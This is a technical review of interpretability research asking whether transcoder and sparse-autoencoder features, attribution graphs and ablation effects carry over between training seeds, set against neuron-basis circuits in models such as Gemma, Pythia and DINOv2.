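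The lower score for CLTs is a concern because Anthropic's published graphs use them. Neuron features may partly explain the lower score. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that, in two public CLTs, features that write more to later layers align less with neurons (correlations between −0.59 and −0.93). If neuron alignment predicts recurrence in CLTs as well, the features that write most to later layers, which shorten the paths in a graph, would be the least likely to recur.

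The training objective made an even larger difference. Transcoders trained on the final output agreed much less across seeds, perhaps because errors in one layer can compensate for errors in another, and how they do so can vary with the seed. Bushnaq and colleagues found evidence of such compensation within single runs. Some of these transcoders performed well when given the original model's activations, but far worse when given activations altered by earlier transcoders.

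Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give to agreement between seeds. They think a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, so two dictionaries could differ and both be right. This is a fair objection to treating every mismatch as an error. It is less helpful to a researcher who wants to report that a particular feature causes an output, because an equally good dictionary might not contain that feature.

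### Which parts of a graph should recur

Neuron features are common in real attribution graphs, especially in late layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski built up to 200 graphs for each of nine public transcoder sets, using prompts of 8 to 20 tokens that the model completed correctly. They counted a feature as a neuron feature if both cosines were above 0.6. The table shows five of the nine sets, with each graph pruned to about ten features per token.

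| Model | Early third of layers | Middle third | Late third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 13% | 24% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11% | 26% | 77% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 14% | 61% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 2B (CLT) | 10% | 27% | 43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (CLT) | 13% | 20% | 38% |

At all three levels of pruning, neuron features made up at least 40% of late-layer nodes in eight of the nine sets, all but the one for Llama 3.2 1B. They never made up more than 33% of early-layer nodes in any set. Stricter pruning usually lowered the early-layer share, while the late-layer share mostly held steady. For most of the Gemma sets, the late-layer share was highest just before the token that the graph explains.

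Together with the seed experiment, these figures suggest that late-layer nodes are more likely than early-layer nodes to recur after retraining. If about 90% of neuron features recur, as they did at layer 22, a new seed should reproduce at least half of the late-layer nodes in a Gemma 3 4B graph. In the early layers, neuron features would account for the recurrence of only about 12% of nodes. In a graph for the Dallas prompt, for example, the "say Austin" features near the output would be more likely to recur than the early features on the word "Dallas".

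Whole paths would recur less often than single features. If nodes in the pruned Gemma 3 4B graphs were independent, only about 2% of paths with one feature from each third of the model would consist entirely of neuron features (0.13 × 0.24 × 0.60). The rest would recur only if their non-neuron features happened to recur.

All of this is an inference from limited data. The recurrence rates come from two runs per setting at a single late layer, and nobody has reported the same test for early layers of a large model. The graphs come from other transcoders, many of which use JumpReLU. If other features recur as often in these transcoders as in the JumpReLU seed runs, early layers could be much more stable than this estimate suggests.

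Testing this directly, by retraining per-layer transcoders with a different seed, may not take much compute. By the paper's estimate, one TopK transcoder takes about three hours to train on an H200 GPU, so all 34 layers of Gemma 3 4B would take roughly 100 GPU-hours per seed.

### Unmatched features can still matter

Shabalin and Piotrowski describe the features outside the neuron group as somewhat arbitrary, and the SAE results seem to support this description. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features account for most of an SAE's function, much as neuron features account for most of a transcoder's Jacobian alignment. But both results are averages over ordinary text, and case studies of particular behaviors are more mixed.

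The clearest case is addition in Llama 3.1 8B, which earlier work had traced to 28 neurons at layer 18 that represent numbers through repeating patterns with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder features that write to the same part of the MLP's output. Three separately trained transcoders had 50, 48 and 87 such features, and most aligned closely with neurons. The transcoders differ in more than their seeds, which makes their agreement more impressive.

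In the dictionary with 87 features, 63 aligned closely with neurons and 24 only moderately. The researchers then subtracted the features' contributions and measured accuracy on addition:

| Removed from the MLP's output | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 24 moderately aligned features | No noticeable change |
| The 63 closely aligned features | 75.2% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 28 original neurons | 23.6% |

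Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that the 24 moderately aligned features are artifacts of incomplete training, but their results make this doubtful. Removing these features has no effect while the other 63 are in place, but lowers accuracy by another 45 points once those 63 have been removed. The moderately aligned features seem to act as a backup, which a test that removes only one group at a time can't detect. A transcoder trained with another seed might split the same computation differently between the two groups.

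An experiment on line breaks gives weaker evidence that neuron features are important. Researchers had earlier found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that track how many characters the current line contains, which helps the model predict when to start a new one. Shabalin and Piotrowski wrapped passages of *Pride and Prejudice* to fixed widths and looked for similar features in Gemma 3 4B. At layer 20, seven of the eight clearest features each followed the activity of a single neuron. Across all layers, only 27 of the 142 candidates were neuron features, though the filter that selected the candidates was loose.

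This case also shows how features could differ between seeds without being arbitrary. Character position varies continuously, and a dictionary must cover it with a limited number of features. One seed might place features at positions 20, 30 and 40, and another at 25, 35 and 45. Few features would match, but both sets would describe character position. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that many inconsistent features may cover continuous structures in this way, but they have not tested this.

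Some features outside the neuron group clearly correspond to real patterns in text. For each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security", the researchers selected the feature in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B that best detected the phrase. In Gemma Scope, the text that activated the selected feature most strongly contained the phrase 75.6% of the time. For neurons, the figure was close to zero. This doesn't show that the model uses these features or that they recur under another seed.

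A network can also perform a neuron's function without having a close copy of that neuron. In a separate experiment, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained an MLP with 2,560 neurons to imitate a Gemma MLP with 10,240. One of the original neurons fires on opening parentheses. No neuron in the smaller MLP closely matched its weights, but several punctuation neurons, led by one for dashes, together pushed the output in the right direction when the original neuron fired. Two transcoders could differ in the same way, with one using a single feature where the other uses several.

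A similar case occurred with a prompt asking Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red". Three neurons at layer 22 respond to the word, but one also responds to "transparent", another to colors in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted". In the Gemma Scope graph, the only related features copy these three neurons. A TopK transcoder's graph instead contains three features whose strongest examples are all the word "red". One is a neuron feature, and the other two combine several neurons. For one of these two, a weighted sum of four neurons matches the decoder direction with a cosine of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the closest single neuron.

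These two transcoders differ in their training recipe and in where they connect to the model, so the seed is not the only possible cause of their differences. Still, the example shows how graphs can mismatch even when they involve largely the same neurons. A researcher with the TopK graph would probably report a "red" concept, while one with the Gemma Scope graph might report a mixture of color, sound and transparency. A node-by-node comparison would count most of the features as different.

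## Experiments that carry graphs and ablations from one seed to another

No published study appears to compare the attribution graphs of whole prompts across retrained transcoders. The closest evidence comes from two November 2026 studies of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In the first, Li takes the graph between two layers of a small language model and rewrites it from one seed's features into another's. In the second, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removes single features from image models and checks whether removing the matching feature from another seed has the same effect.

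Some papers report the stability of circuits "across seeds" without retraining the dictionary. In *CircuitSteer* (2026), for example, the seed determines which example texts the method uses to find a circuit in Gemma-2 2B. Between two draws of examples, the edges had a Jaccard overlap of 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy. The steering vectors, built by averaging the circuits' decoder directions, agreed much better, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97. Many edges can therefore change without changing the steering vector much, at least when the features are fixed.

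### One step of a graph under six seeds

The graph study uses TopK SAEs with 16,384 features and k = 32 on the residual stream at layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M. Six runs differ in both starting weights and data order, and two differ only in data order. All eight reconstruct the activations almost equally well, leaving about 11% of the variance unexplained at layer 3 and 16% at layer 4.

The edges run from layer 3 features to layer 4 features on the same token. Li computed them at 1,024 positions in ordinary text, each from a different passage. There are no edges between tokens, no logits, no pruning and no supernodes, so the edges cover roughly one step of an attribution graph.

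The table gives the graph reconstruction score for rebuilding seed A's graph from seed B's, averaged over the 30 ordered pairs of seeds. A perfect copy scores 1.

| Features of A | Features of B | One-to-one matching | Sparse maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Active only | All | – | 0.85 |
| Active only | Active only | 0.36 | 0.47 |

The advantage of sparse maps in the first row would be expected if seeds divide the same subspaces differently, as Gerasimov and colleagues found for unstable features. The score rises to 0.85 for A's active features, probably because the features that fire often are also the ones both seeds learn well.

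The last row comes closest to comparing two attribution graphs, since each graph would contain only its own active features. A score of 0.47 is poor because the typical error is then about 73% as large as the typical edge. The advantage of sparse maps over one-to-one matching also shrinks, from 0.35 to 0.11, so a more flexible matching rule would help less with real attribution graphs than the first row suggests.

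These averages hardly depend on which seeds are compared. On the graph of all features, the sparse maps scored between 0.566 and 0.572 for all 30 pairs, so two seeds would have been enough for an average of this kind.

### What the maps are made of

The sparse maps show how complicated the relationship between two seeds is. The table gives the number of seed B vectors needed to approximate one seed A vector within the tolerance, which is as close as a single match with a cosine of 0.9.

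| Vectors of B needed | Decoder directions, layer 3 | Encoder directions, layer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 12% |
| 2 to 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 to 32 | 36% | 8% |
| Not reached with 32 | 29% | 76% |

Li decided in advance that a map should represent at least half the vectors, using a median of no more than four features per vector. Neither column meets this standard. Most of A's features are neither copies of B's features nor simple blends of two or three of them.

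The encoder directions are much harder to translate than the decoder directions. When the two runs share starting weights and differ only in data order, the share of encoder directions that never reach the tolerance falls from 76% to 58%. This suggests that some of the mismatch is left over from the random starting weights, as with the encoders in the retrained Gemma transcoders.

The graph of active features can score 0.85 even though three quarters of the encoder directions have no adequate translation, for two reasons. The percentages in the table count every feature equally, including those that rarely fire, while the graph score depends mostly on the strongest edges. And a vector that misses the tolerance is still partly reproduced.

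Li also compared changing the seed with changing the dictionary size. When Li translated an SAE with 2,048 features into one with 16,384, 86% of the decoder directions that could be represented needed at least two vectors. The figure was 88% between two SAEs of the larger size with different seeds, after the same amount of training. By this measure, changing the seed rearranges the features about as much as making the dictionary eight times larger.

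### Features below the cutoff

Dropping B's inactive features causes the largest loss in the graph study, lowering the score from 0.85 to 0.47. The maps often translate a feature of A that is active on a token into several features of B, some of which are inactive on that token. Dropping these features accounts for 0.38 of the total error of 0.53, and imperfect maps account for the other 0.15.

This problem mostly doesn't affect features with a close counterpart, since the counterpart is usually active on the same token. But only about 20% of layer 3 features have a nearest neighbor in another seed with a cosine similarity above 0.9.

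To find out which missing features matter, Li restored some of B's inactive features. Restoring the tenth of them closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, bringing the score to about 0.75, while restoring a random tenth recovered only 11%. Much of what seed A's graph contains is therefore also present in seed B, in features that scored too low to count as active.

However, "near the cutoff" is a loose category here. A tenth of the inactive features is about 1,600 per layer at each token, or 50 times the number of active ones. A person couldn't read a graph with that many extra nodes, but a program that compares two graphs could still use them. Before counting a feature as missing from seed B, the program could check whether B has counterparts with scores slightly below the cutoff.

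### The same starting weights with a different data order

Sharing the starting weights does surprisingly little to keep the graphs the same. The table compares the two kinds of pairs.

| Score | Different starting weights and data order | Different data order only |
|---|---|---|
| All features, one-to-one matching | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| All features, sparse maps | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| A's active features, all of B's | 0.85 | 0.85 |
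| Active features only | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Loss from dropping inactive features | 0.38 | 0.34 |

One-to-one matching improves the most, but the score for active features rises only from 0.47 to 0.51. Transcoders trained from the same starting weights on shuffled data would still give quite different graphs. The evidence for this is one pair of runs, scored in both directions. The study also has no runs with different starting weights and the same data order, so it can't show how much the starting weights alone matter.

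The overlap between dictionaries shows the same pattern during training. With different starting weights, the share of features with a nearest-neighbor similarity above 0.9 rises to 20% after 200 million activations. With shared starting weights, the two dictionaries start identical and diverge until only 30% of their features match. The two percentages were still converging when training ended.

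The variety of the training data also affects the overlap between seeds. When Li trained SAEs for many passes over only 12,288 distinct activations, the overlap stayed below 0.4%.

### Why TopK features switch on and off

Retraining shifts the encoder scores, and many features lie close enough to the TopK cutoff for a small shift to change which ones are selected. Li measured this sensitivity without changing the seed. In five public pairs of TopK SAEs at neighboring layers of small Pythia models, setting one upstream feature to zero changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Reducing its activation by 10% did so in 19% to 25%.

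Ordinary attribution graphs miss these switches. In the earlier margin example, b₂ was active with a score of 1.41, ahead of a third feature at 1.38. If removing an upstream feature lowers the score of b₂ by 0.05, the third feature replaces it and the activation of b₂ falls from 1.41 to zero. An ordinary graph would predict a fall of only 0.05, because it holds the set of active features fixed.

When an ablation changed which features were selected, the features that switched on or off accounted for an average of 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations, depending on the SAE pair. Their activations typically changed 6 to 10 times as much as their scores.

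As a remedy, Li proposes the margin graph. It keeps the predicted change in score for every feature, including the inactive ones, and then applies TopK again to the new scores. The table gives the median error after removing one upstream feature, where an error of 1 means the prediction is no better than predicting no change.

| SAEs | Ordinary graph | Margin graph |
|---|---|---|
| Public TopK, Pythia-70M | 0.739 | 0.121 |
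| TopK trained for the seed comparison | 0.842 | 0.050 |
| Public ReLU, Pythia-70M-deduped | 0.075 | 0.022 |

The improvement is smaller when several features are removed together, as when ablating a supernode. With 16 features removed, the margin graph's error was 0.458 on the SAEs trained for the seed comparison, compared with 0.551 for the ordinary graph. On the public TopK pair, the margin graph's error was slightly higher than the ordinary graph's, at 0.670 compared with 0.631.

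With ReLU, the ordinary graph is already accurate. Removing one feature still made at least one other feature cross zero in 69% of cases, but those features accounted for only 5% of the squared change, because a ReLU activation decreases continuously to zero instead of jumping there.

ReLU graphs should probably lose less between seeds for the same reason, and Paulo and Belrose found more shared features in SAEs trained with an L1 loss. But the comparison here is within one trained dictionary for each rule, and the graph study has no retrained ReLU SAEs. The public ReLU and TopK SAEs also differ in training code and data. JumpReLU should fall in between, because one feature can't displace another but an activation still jumps when its score crosses the feature's own cutoff.

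### When better activations predict the output worse

In the only test of how well the two graphs predict the model's output, the margin graph did worse than an ordinary graph, even though it predicts activations far better.

Li used prompts such as "The author near the cabinets", where the next word should be a verb that agrees with "author". For each feature active at the last token, Li reduced its activation at layer 3 or set it to zero, and recorded how the model's preference for the correct verb form changed. Li then inserted each graph's predicted activations at layer 4 and compared the resulting change in preference with the recorded one. The SAE's reconstruction error stayed at its original value. The table covers the 4,893 interventions that had a noticeable effect.

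| Activations inserted at layer 4 | Mean error, in logits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary graph's prediction | 0.146 |
| Ordinary graph's prediction plus random features | 0.185 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Exact activations after the intervention | 0.269 |
| Margin graph's prediction | 0.285 |

The main problem is that the reconstruction error stayed fixed. Better predictions of the activations wouldn't be enough, since even the exact activations did worse than predicting no change. When one feature replaces another, the SAE's output changes by roughly the cutoff times the difference between their decoder directions, however small the change in the model. In the public TopK SAEs, the features that switched typically added a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the model's own. In the real model, the reconstruction error changes at the same time and cancels the excess.

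Two seeds can disagree about which features near the cutoff are active, even when the features and the error together add up to the same activation. In the verb test, the features that switched on accounted for only 8% of the real effect on the output. If the features that differ between seeds matter as little, the score of 0.47 overstates the disagreement. But that is a large extrapolation from one task and one pair of SAEs, where an intervention, not retraining, changed which features were active. The ablations across seeds are more direct evidence.

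### Removing a feature and its match

The ablation study used two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn an image into one vector for each small patch. In each of three settings, Li trained five ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, each from a different seed. The seed determined both the starting weights and the data order. Li then sampled 128 features from each SAE and used the Hungarian algorithm to match each one to a feature in each of the other four, giving 2,560 pairs per setting.

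To test a pair, the experiment removes the first feature by subtracting its activation times its decoder direction from every patch vector at one layer. The rest of the encoder then runs as usual. Let δ be the resulting change in the encoder's output. Removing the matched feature in the same way gives a second change, δ′. The error is

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

where both sums run over 500 images that the SAEs did not train on. The pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, so the difference between the two effects must be no more than half the size of the first effect. For example, a match with exactly half the original effect just passes, and one with no effect at all has an error of 1.

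| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the SAE | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Active features per token | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | 512 (20%) | 1,338 (52%) | 2,016 (79%) |
| Pairs that pass | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Pass rate when both cosines exceed 0.7 | 59% | 79% | 89% |

The passes are very unlikely to be accidental. When Li shuffled the matches among the sampled features, none of 4,608 pairs passed. None passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions that stayed fixed during training. In a third control, with SAEs trained on random noise that had the same covariance as the real activations, one pair out of 5,120 passed.

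The pass rate varies widely across the three settings, which differ in too many ways to identify one cause. Dictionary size seems to matter. In an earlier setting that Li used to develop the test, SAEs with 6,144 features at layer 11 of DINOv2 had a pass rate of 41%, compared with 70% for the SAEs half that size. The SAEs at layer 6 have far more active features per token than the others, which may contribute to their low rate. The training data may also have lowered all the rates. It came from only 4,000 images, so each DINOv2 SAE was trained on the same million or so tokens about 80 times.

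No pair of features passed unless both its encoder and decoder cosines exceeded 0.7. This supports the strict matching rule used in many of the seed experiments, but only as a first filter, because 11% to 41% of the pairs that met the rule still failed. If language models behave similarly, the published percentages of shared features overestimate how many features can replace each other in an ablation.

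A match in decoder direction alone is even weaker evidence. Li made copies of the SAEs in which each feature kept its decoder but received another feature's encoder. All 640 pairs then had a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none passed the test.

### A cheaper test at the edited layer

Running the rest of the model for every ablation is slow, so Li also compared what the two features add at the edited layer itself. There the same error has a simple form:

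ε = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the two features' activations across all tokens, and r is the overall size of the second feature's activations divided by that of the first. The error is zero only if the features write in the same direction, fire on the same tokens and are equally strong.

By this formula, the lowest possible error for a given c and ρ is 1 − (cρ)², which occurs when r = cρ. A pair can therefore pass the test, which requires an error below 0.25, only if cρ is at least 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 has an error of at least 0.51, even if its two features fire in exactly the same places. With a cosine of 0.9, the pair can pass only if ρ is at least 0.96.

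A rule that predicted the final outcome from this layer error was wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. A rule that used only the directions, requiring a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71, was wrong for 57 to 86. Li added the layer rule after seeing the main results, which would normally be a reason for caution, but it also made fewer mistakes than the cosine rule on new images and on a new sample of features. At layer 6 of DINOv2, the layer rule added about 0.01 seconds per pair, compared with 1.08 seconds for running the later layers.

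The formula would work just as well for per-layer transcoders, since each of their features also adds its activation times a decoder direction. For a cross-layer transcoder, c would have to compare all of a feature's decoder directions together. With either type, a researcher could use the formula to screen feature matches between two seeds before comparing the seeds' graphs.

The screen isn't perfect. One pair had a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451 because later layers amplified the small difference, and the same problem recurred on a third set of images. The full ablation is therefore still worth running for the few features on which a conclusion depends.

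### Several features in place of one

If one seed splits a feature that another seed keeps whole, ablating a single match can't reproduce the effect of ablating the whole feature. Li therefore tried replacements that combine several features from the second SAE. One method selected up to eight features, choosing each to bring their sum closer to the original feature's contribution. The other used ridge regression to fit a weight for every feature in the second SAE.

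| Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single match | 304 | 1,057 | 1,790 |
| Up to eight features | 304 | 1,058 | 1,795 |
| Weighted sum of all features | 345 | 1,104 | 1,852 |

The combinations hardly helped. For pairs that failed the 0.7 rule, even the weighted sums passed at most 11 times in any setting, so simple splitting can't explain most of the failures.

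The graph study's more comparable figures are those for active features only, where combining features raised the score from 0.36 to 0.47. Its larger increase, from 0.22 to 0.57, looks inconsistent with the ablation result, but the maps behind it combine directions and can use a feature whether or not it is active. The ablation replacements can only remove what the second SAE's features add on each image.

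Fixed weights are also a limitation. In the two-basis example, when d₁ and d₂ have activations of 3 and 1, removing d₁ requires subtracting 0.75 times the contribution of b₁ and 1.5 times that of b₂. When the activations are 3 and 2, the weights are 0.6 and 3. No single pair of weights is right for both inputs, even though the two dictionaries contain the same information. Removing both features in a dictionary would have the same effect under either seed.

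The ablation study replaces only one feature at a time, so its pass rates could underestimate how often supernodes, which are groups of related features, would pass. For attribution graphs, it would be more informative to remove a whole supernode under one seed and the corresponding supernode under another. Researchers already test supernodes as groups within one dictionary, as in the swap from Texas to California.

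### Features that work in every seed

Some features carry over much more reliably than others. Of the 640 features sampled in each of the three settings, 50, 211 and 368 passed with their matches in all four other seeds. If every feature had the same chance of passing in each seed, we would expect about 0, 19 and 153. This agrees with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that some features recur in nearly every run and others in almost none.

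Testing a feature in one extra seed is therefore quite informative. If a pass was picked at random from all the passes in other seeds, the chance that its feature passed in all four was 66% to 82%, depending on the setting. In the two settings with 6,144 features, the features that passed in all four seeds also tended to be important to the SAE. In nine of the ten SAEs, they reconstructed more of the layer's variance than any of 200 random sets of the same size. With 3,072 features, this was true of only one SAE in five.

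Li also tried to test whether features that pass keep the same meaning, by naming each feature after the type of object it mostly fired on. More than nine in ten features got no name, so the planned comparison wasn't possible. Where both features in a pair had names, the names agreed for all 201 pairs that passed, but also for 29 of the 30 that failed. Two features can evidently respond to the same kind of object and still have different effects when removed. The same could be true of two supernodes that a researcher labeled "Texas" under different seeds.

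## Comparisons that explain the same prompts with different kinds of features

Researchers have explained similar prompts with per-layer transcoders, cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) and the model's own neurons. They didn't vary the seed in these comparisons, but the results are still relevant because switching to another kind of feature usually changes more than retraining a transcoder does. If a Texas supernode (a group of features related to Texas) appears with all three kinds, it probably doesn't depend on the seed used to train one transcoder.

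A difference between graphs from cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) and per-layer transcoders doesn't show that either graph depends on the seed. The two kinds of transcoder have different training objectives, so their graphs can differ in the same way under every seed. For example, graphs from five CLTs trained with different seeds might all omit a step that appears in every per-layer transcoder graph. Agreement can also mislead if the same person or program labels the features in both graphs and is biased toward finding the same thing.

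### The intermediate place in 100 prompts

The Dallas prompt is a two-hop question, in which the model has to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) wrote 100 such prompts, one for each US state and 50 for other countries. They built the graphs on Gemma-2 2B with Google's public per-layer transcoders and pruned each graph to about 40 to 80 nodes.

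GPT-5 mini then grouped the features into supernodes. It first described each feature, using five texts that activate it and the output tokens it promotes or suppresses. Next it sorted the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigned the rest in batches, and made a final pass to merge or drop groups. This costs about five cents per graph.

The method found a supernode for the intermediate place in 97 of the 100 prompts. In two of the other three, the graph contained suitable features, but the method failed to group them. In the last, the pruned graph had no such feature.

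Patel and colleagues tested whether these supernodes matter by changing their activations in the model. Suppressing the supernode for the intermediate place lowered the probability of the correct capital, and doubling its activation raised it, including on prompts that the model had originally answered wrongly. This evidence would be more convincing if they had also suppressed other groups of equal influence, since suppressing almost any important group could make the correct answer less likely.

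All 100 graphs use one set of transcoders, but the result is still evidence about the effect of the seed. Each state presumably needs its own features. If the seed largely determined which states get them, one set of transcoders would lack features for many states, but this set lacks them for at most a few. A retrained set would probably also cover nearly all the states, unless this set was unusually lucky. By the same reasoning, features for the planned rhyme words in Claude 3.5 Haiku seem less likely to reappear after retraining, because Lindsey and colleagues found them in only about half the poems.

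This argument concerns only whether some feature for the place exists, not whether the same features would make up the group under another seed.

### Labels that are too easy to match

Patel and colleagues compared their automatic supernodes with human-made ones on 15 published graphs. They gave a language model the description of a supernode and ten feature descriptions, and asked which of the ten belonged to it. The automatic groups were coherent by this test. The model was right 83% of the time for automatic groups about the size of the human-made ones, 67% for the human-made groups and 22% for random groups.

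However, groups can be coherent without describing the mechanism a model uses, as results on addition show. Earlier work had found that language models add numbers along two parallel routes, one for the exact last digit and one for the approximate size of the answer. Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 addition prompts, such as "114+405=". The 1,885 resulting supernodes scored 87% on the same coherence test, but only 12 of them, less than 1%, had names that described an arithmetic mechanism. By contrast, 65% had names for surface tokens, such as plus signs or particular digits, and 29% had names for saying a number.

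Supernode labels that name something already in the prompt would make two seeds look more alike than they are. Almost any graph of an addition prompt will contain a supernode called "plus signs", so finding one under both seeds is little evidence that the two graphs describe the same method of adding. If both graphs contain a supernode called "Vermont" for a prompt that never mentions Vermont, the match is much less likely to be a coincidence.

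The group labels aren't fully independent of the annotator, because GPT-5 mini sees the prompt and the model's three most likely next tokens while it sorts the features. Its prior knowledge that Burlington is in Vermont could bias it toward forming a Vermont group, although its instructions are to take names from the feature descriptions. A stricter comparison between seeds would hide the prompt from the annotator.

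### The same prompts explained with neurons

Patel and colleagues also explained the 100 capital prompts with Gemma's MLP neurons. They used ADAG's code to build the graphs and the same annotator to group the nodes. They also collected example texts for each neuron to match those available for the transcoder features. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so they described the two cases separately. The table gives averages per graph.

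| | MLP neurons | Transcoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 148.1 | 44.6 |
| Nodes placed in a supernode | 32.1 | 26.8 |
| Share placed in a supernode | 21.6% | 60.2% |

Part of the gap arises because the list of neurons is longer and so includes weaker nodes. When Patel and colleagues applied their method to the top 150 transcoder features on the 15 published graphs, it grouped about 45% of them. This is still twice the share of neurons it grouped, though the prompts were different.

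Some supernodes in the transcoder graphs are missing from the neuron graphs. For the Burlington prompt, the missing supernode is Vermont. For a prompt about Wilmington, which is in Delaware, the missing supernodes are Philadelphia and New Jersey. The absence of Vermont at least shows that the annotator doesn't add the intermediate place every time it can guess it.

Patel and colleagues don't report how many of the 100 intermediate places the neuron graphs recovered, so we can't compare that number with the 97. The missing group also doesn't show that Gemma answers the Burlington question without using Vermont, because several neurons might carry the information together, with none specific enough to get the label.

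### The Dallas case study in another model

In an earlier study, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that previous comparisons made neurons look worse than they are, for two reasons. Those comparisons used the MLP's output vector, which mixes all the neurons together, instead of individual neurons' activations. They also used a noisy method to estimate each unit's importance, which Arora and colleagues replaced with one that freezes the nonlinear parts of the model, much as an attribution graph does.

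They tested both changes on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete". They kept a chosen set of neurons, set all the others to their average activations, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. Using neuron activations instead of MLP outputs made the required circuits about 100 times smaller. With both changes, about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the preference, making the circuit as compact as one built from sparse autoencoder (SAE) features.

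Arora and colleagues then traced the Dallas question in the chat version of the same model and found 257 neurons with a substantial effect on the output. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups: "capital", "state", Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had described the same categories in Haiku using a CLT.

Steering supported the labels. Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states, which is more specific evidence for the label than a drop in the probability of "Austin" would be. Adjusting the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron could also switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 state-capital questions.

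The match with the published graph is less exact than the labels suggest. Of the two neurons in the Dallas group, one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. One of the three "say Austin" neurons promotes words ending in "un". The 23 neurons are also only 9% of those the tracing found, and Arora and colleagues chose them by hand after the earlier categories were known. Someone who had never seen the Haiku graph might have formed different groups.

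This comparison differs from the original study in both the language model and the kind of feature, so the agreement suggests that language models commonly solve this problem by using Texas as an intermediate step. It can't show whether a second CLT for Haiku would contain the same Texas features. The neuron graphs of Gemma are more informative on that question because the language model stays the same.

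### What neurons have instead of a seed

A neuron graph doesn't depend on a dictionary seed, because the neurons and the directions they write in are already part of the language model. The neurons' contributions add up exactly to the MLP's output, apart from any constant term, so the graph needs no error nodes. Tracing the same prompt twice with the same settings gives the same nodes and edges, and only their labels and groups can vary.

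Neurons are a useful reference for comparing seeds because every transcoder is trained to reproduce the output of the same MLP. If a group of neurons carries a Texas signal, each transcoder has to reproduce that signal or leave it in the error node. If one seed's graph has no Texas group, its transcoder has either spread the signal over features with other labels or missed it. A researcher can find out which by comparing the features' outputs with those of the Texas neurons.

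Whether neurons are readable enough for this has been the main doubt, and three studies from November 2026 address it:

- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output instead of only what makes them fire. In work for Anthropic's fellows program, they found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs look unrelated, but in both cases it adds the token "John".
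- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a few of its many small MLPs. They found that most neurons have one role, or one that matters far more than the rest, though some do combine unrelated roles.
- inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model needs on each token to keep its predictions nearly unchanged. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises about twentyfold.

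The last result points to the main drawback of using neurons, which is that the circuits are large. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges in their most accurate edge-based circuits to preserve over 80% of the model's preference for the right verb, and they say that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is too large for a person to interpret easily. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although the neurons involved mostly represent related concepts.

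The other drawback is that a concept may exist only as a combination of neurons. No neuron in the Dallas group is specific to Dallas, and the Vermont supernode is missing from the Burlington graph. A transcoder can learn one feature for such a combination, but these features are also the most likely to change with a new seed, since features that copy a single neuron recur far more often than others. Neuron graphs avoid the seed problem partly because whoever groups the neurons does the combining, rather than a trained transcoder.

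### How a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step

A CLT can combine more steps into one feature than a per-layer transcoder can, because a single CLT feature can write to many layers. This helps when several consecutive layers strengthen the same concept, but it can also hide a real step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this with a toy model whose mechanism is known because its weights were set by hand.

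The toy model takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each equal to 1 or −1, and computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first MLP has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f equals 1, and otherwise both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second MLP has one neuron,

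i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

which equals 1 only if both pairs differ. The answer therefore takes two steps, and the second step reads the results of the first.

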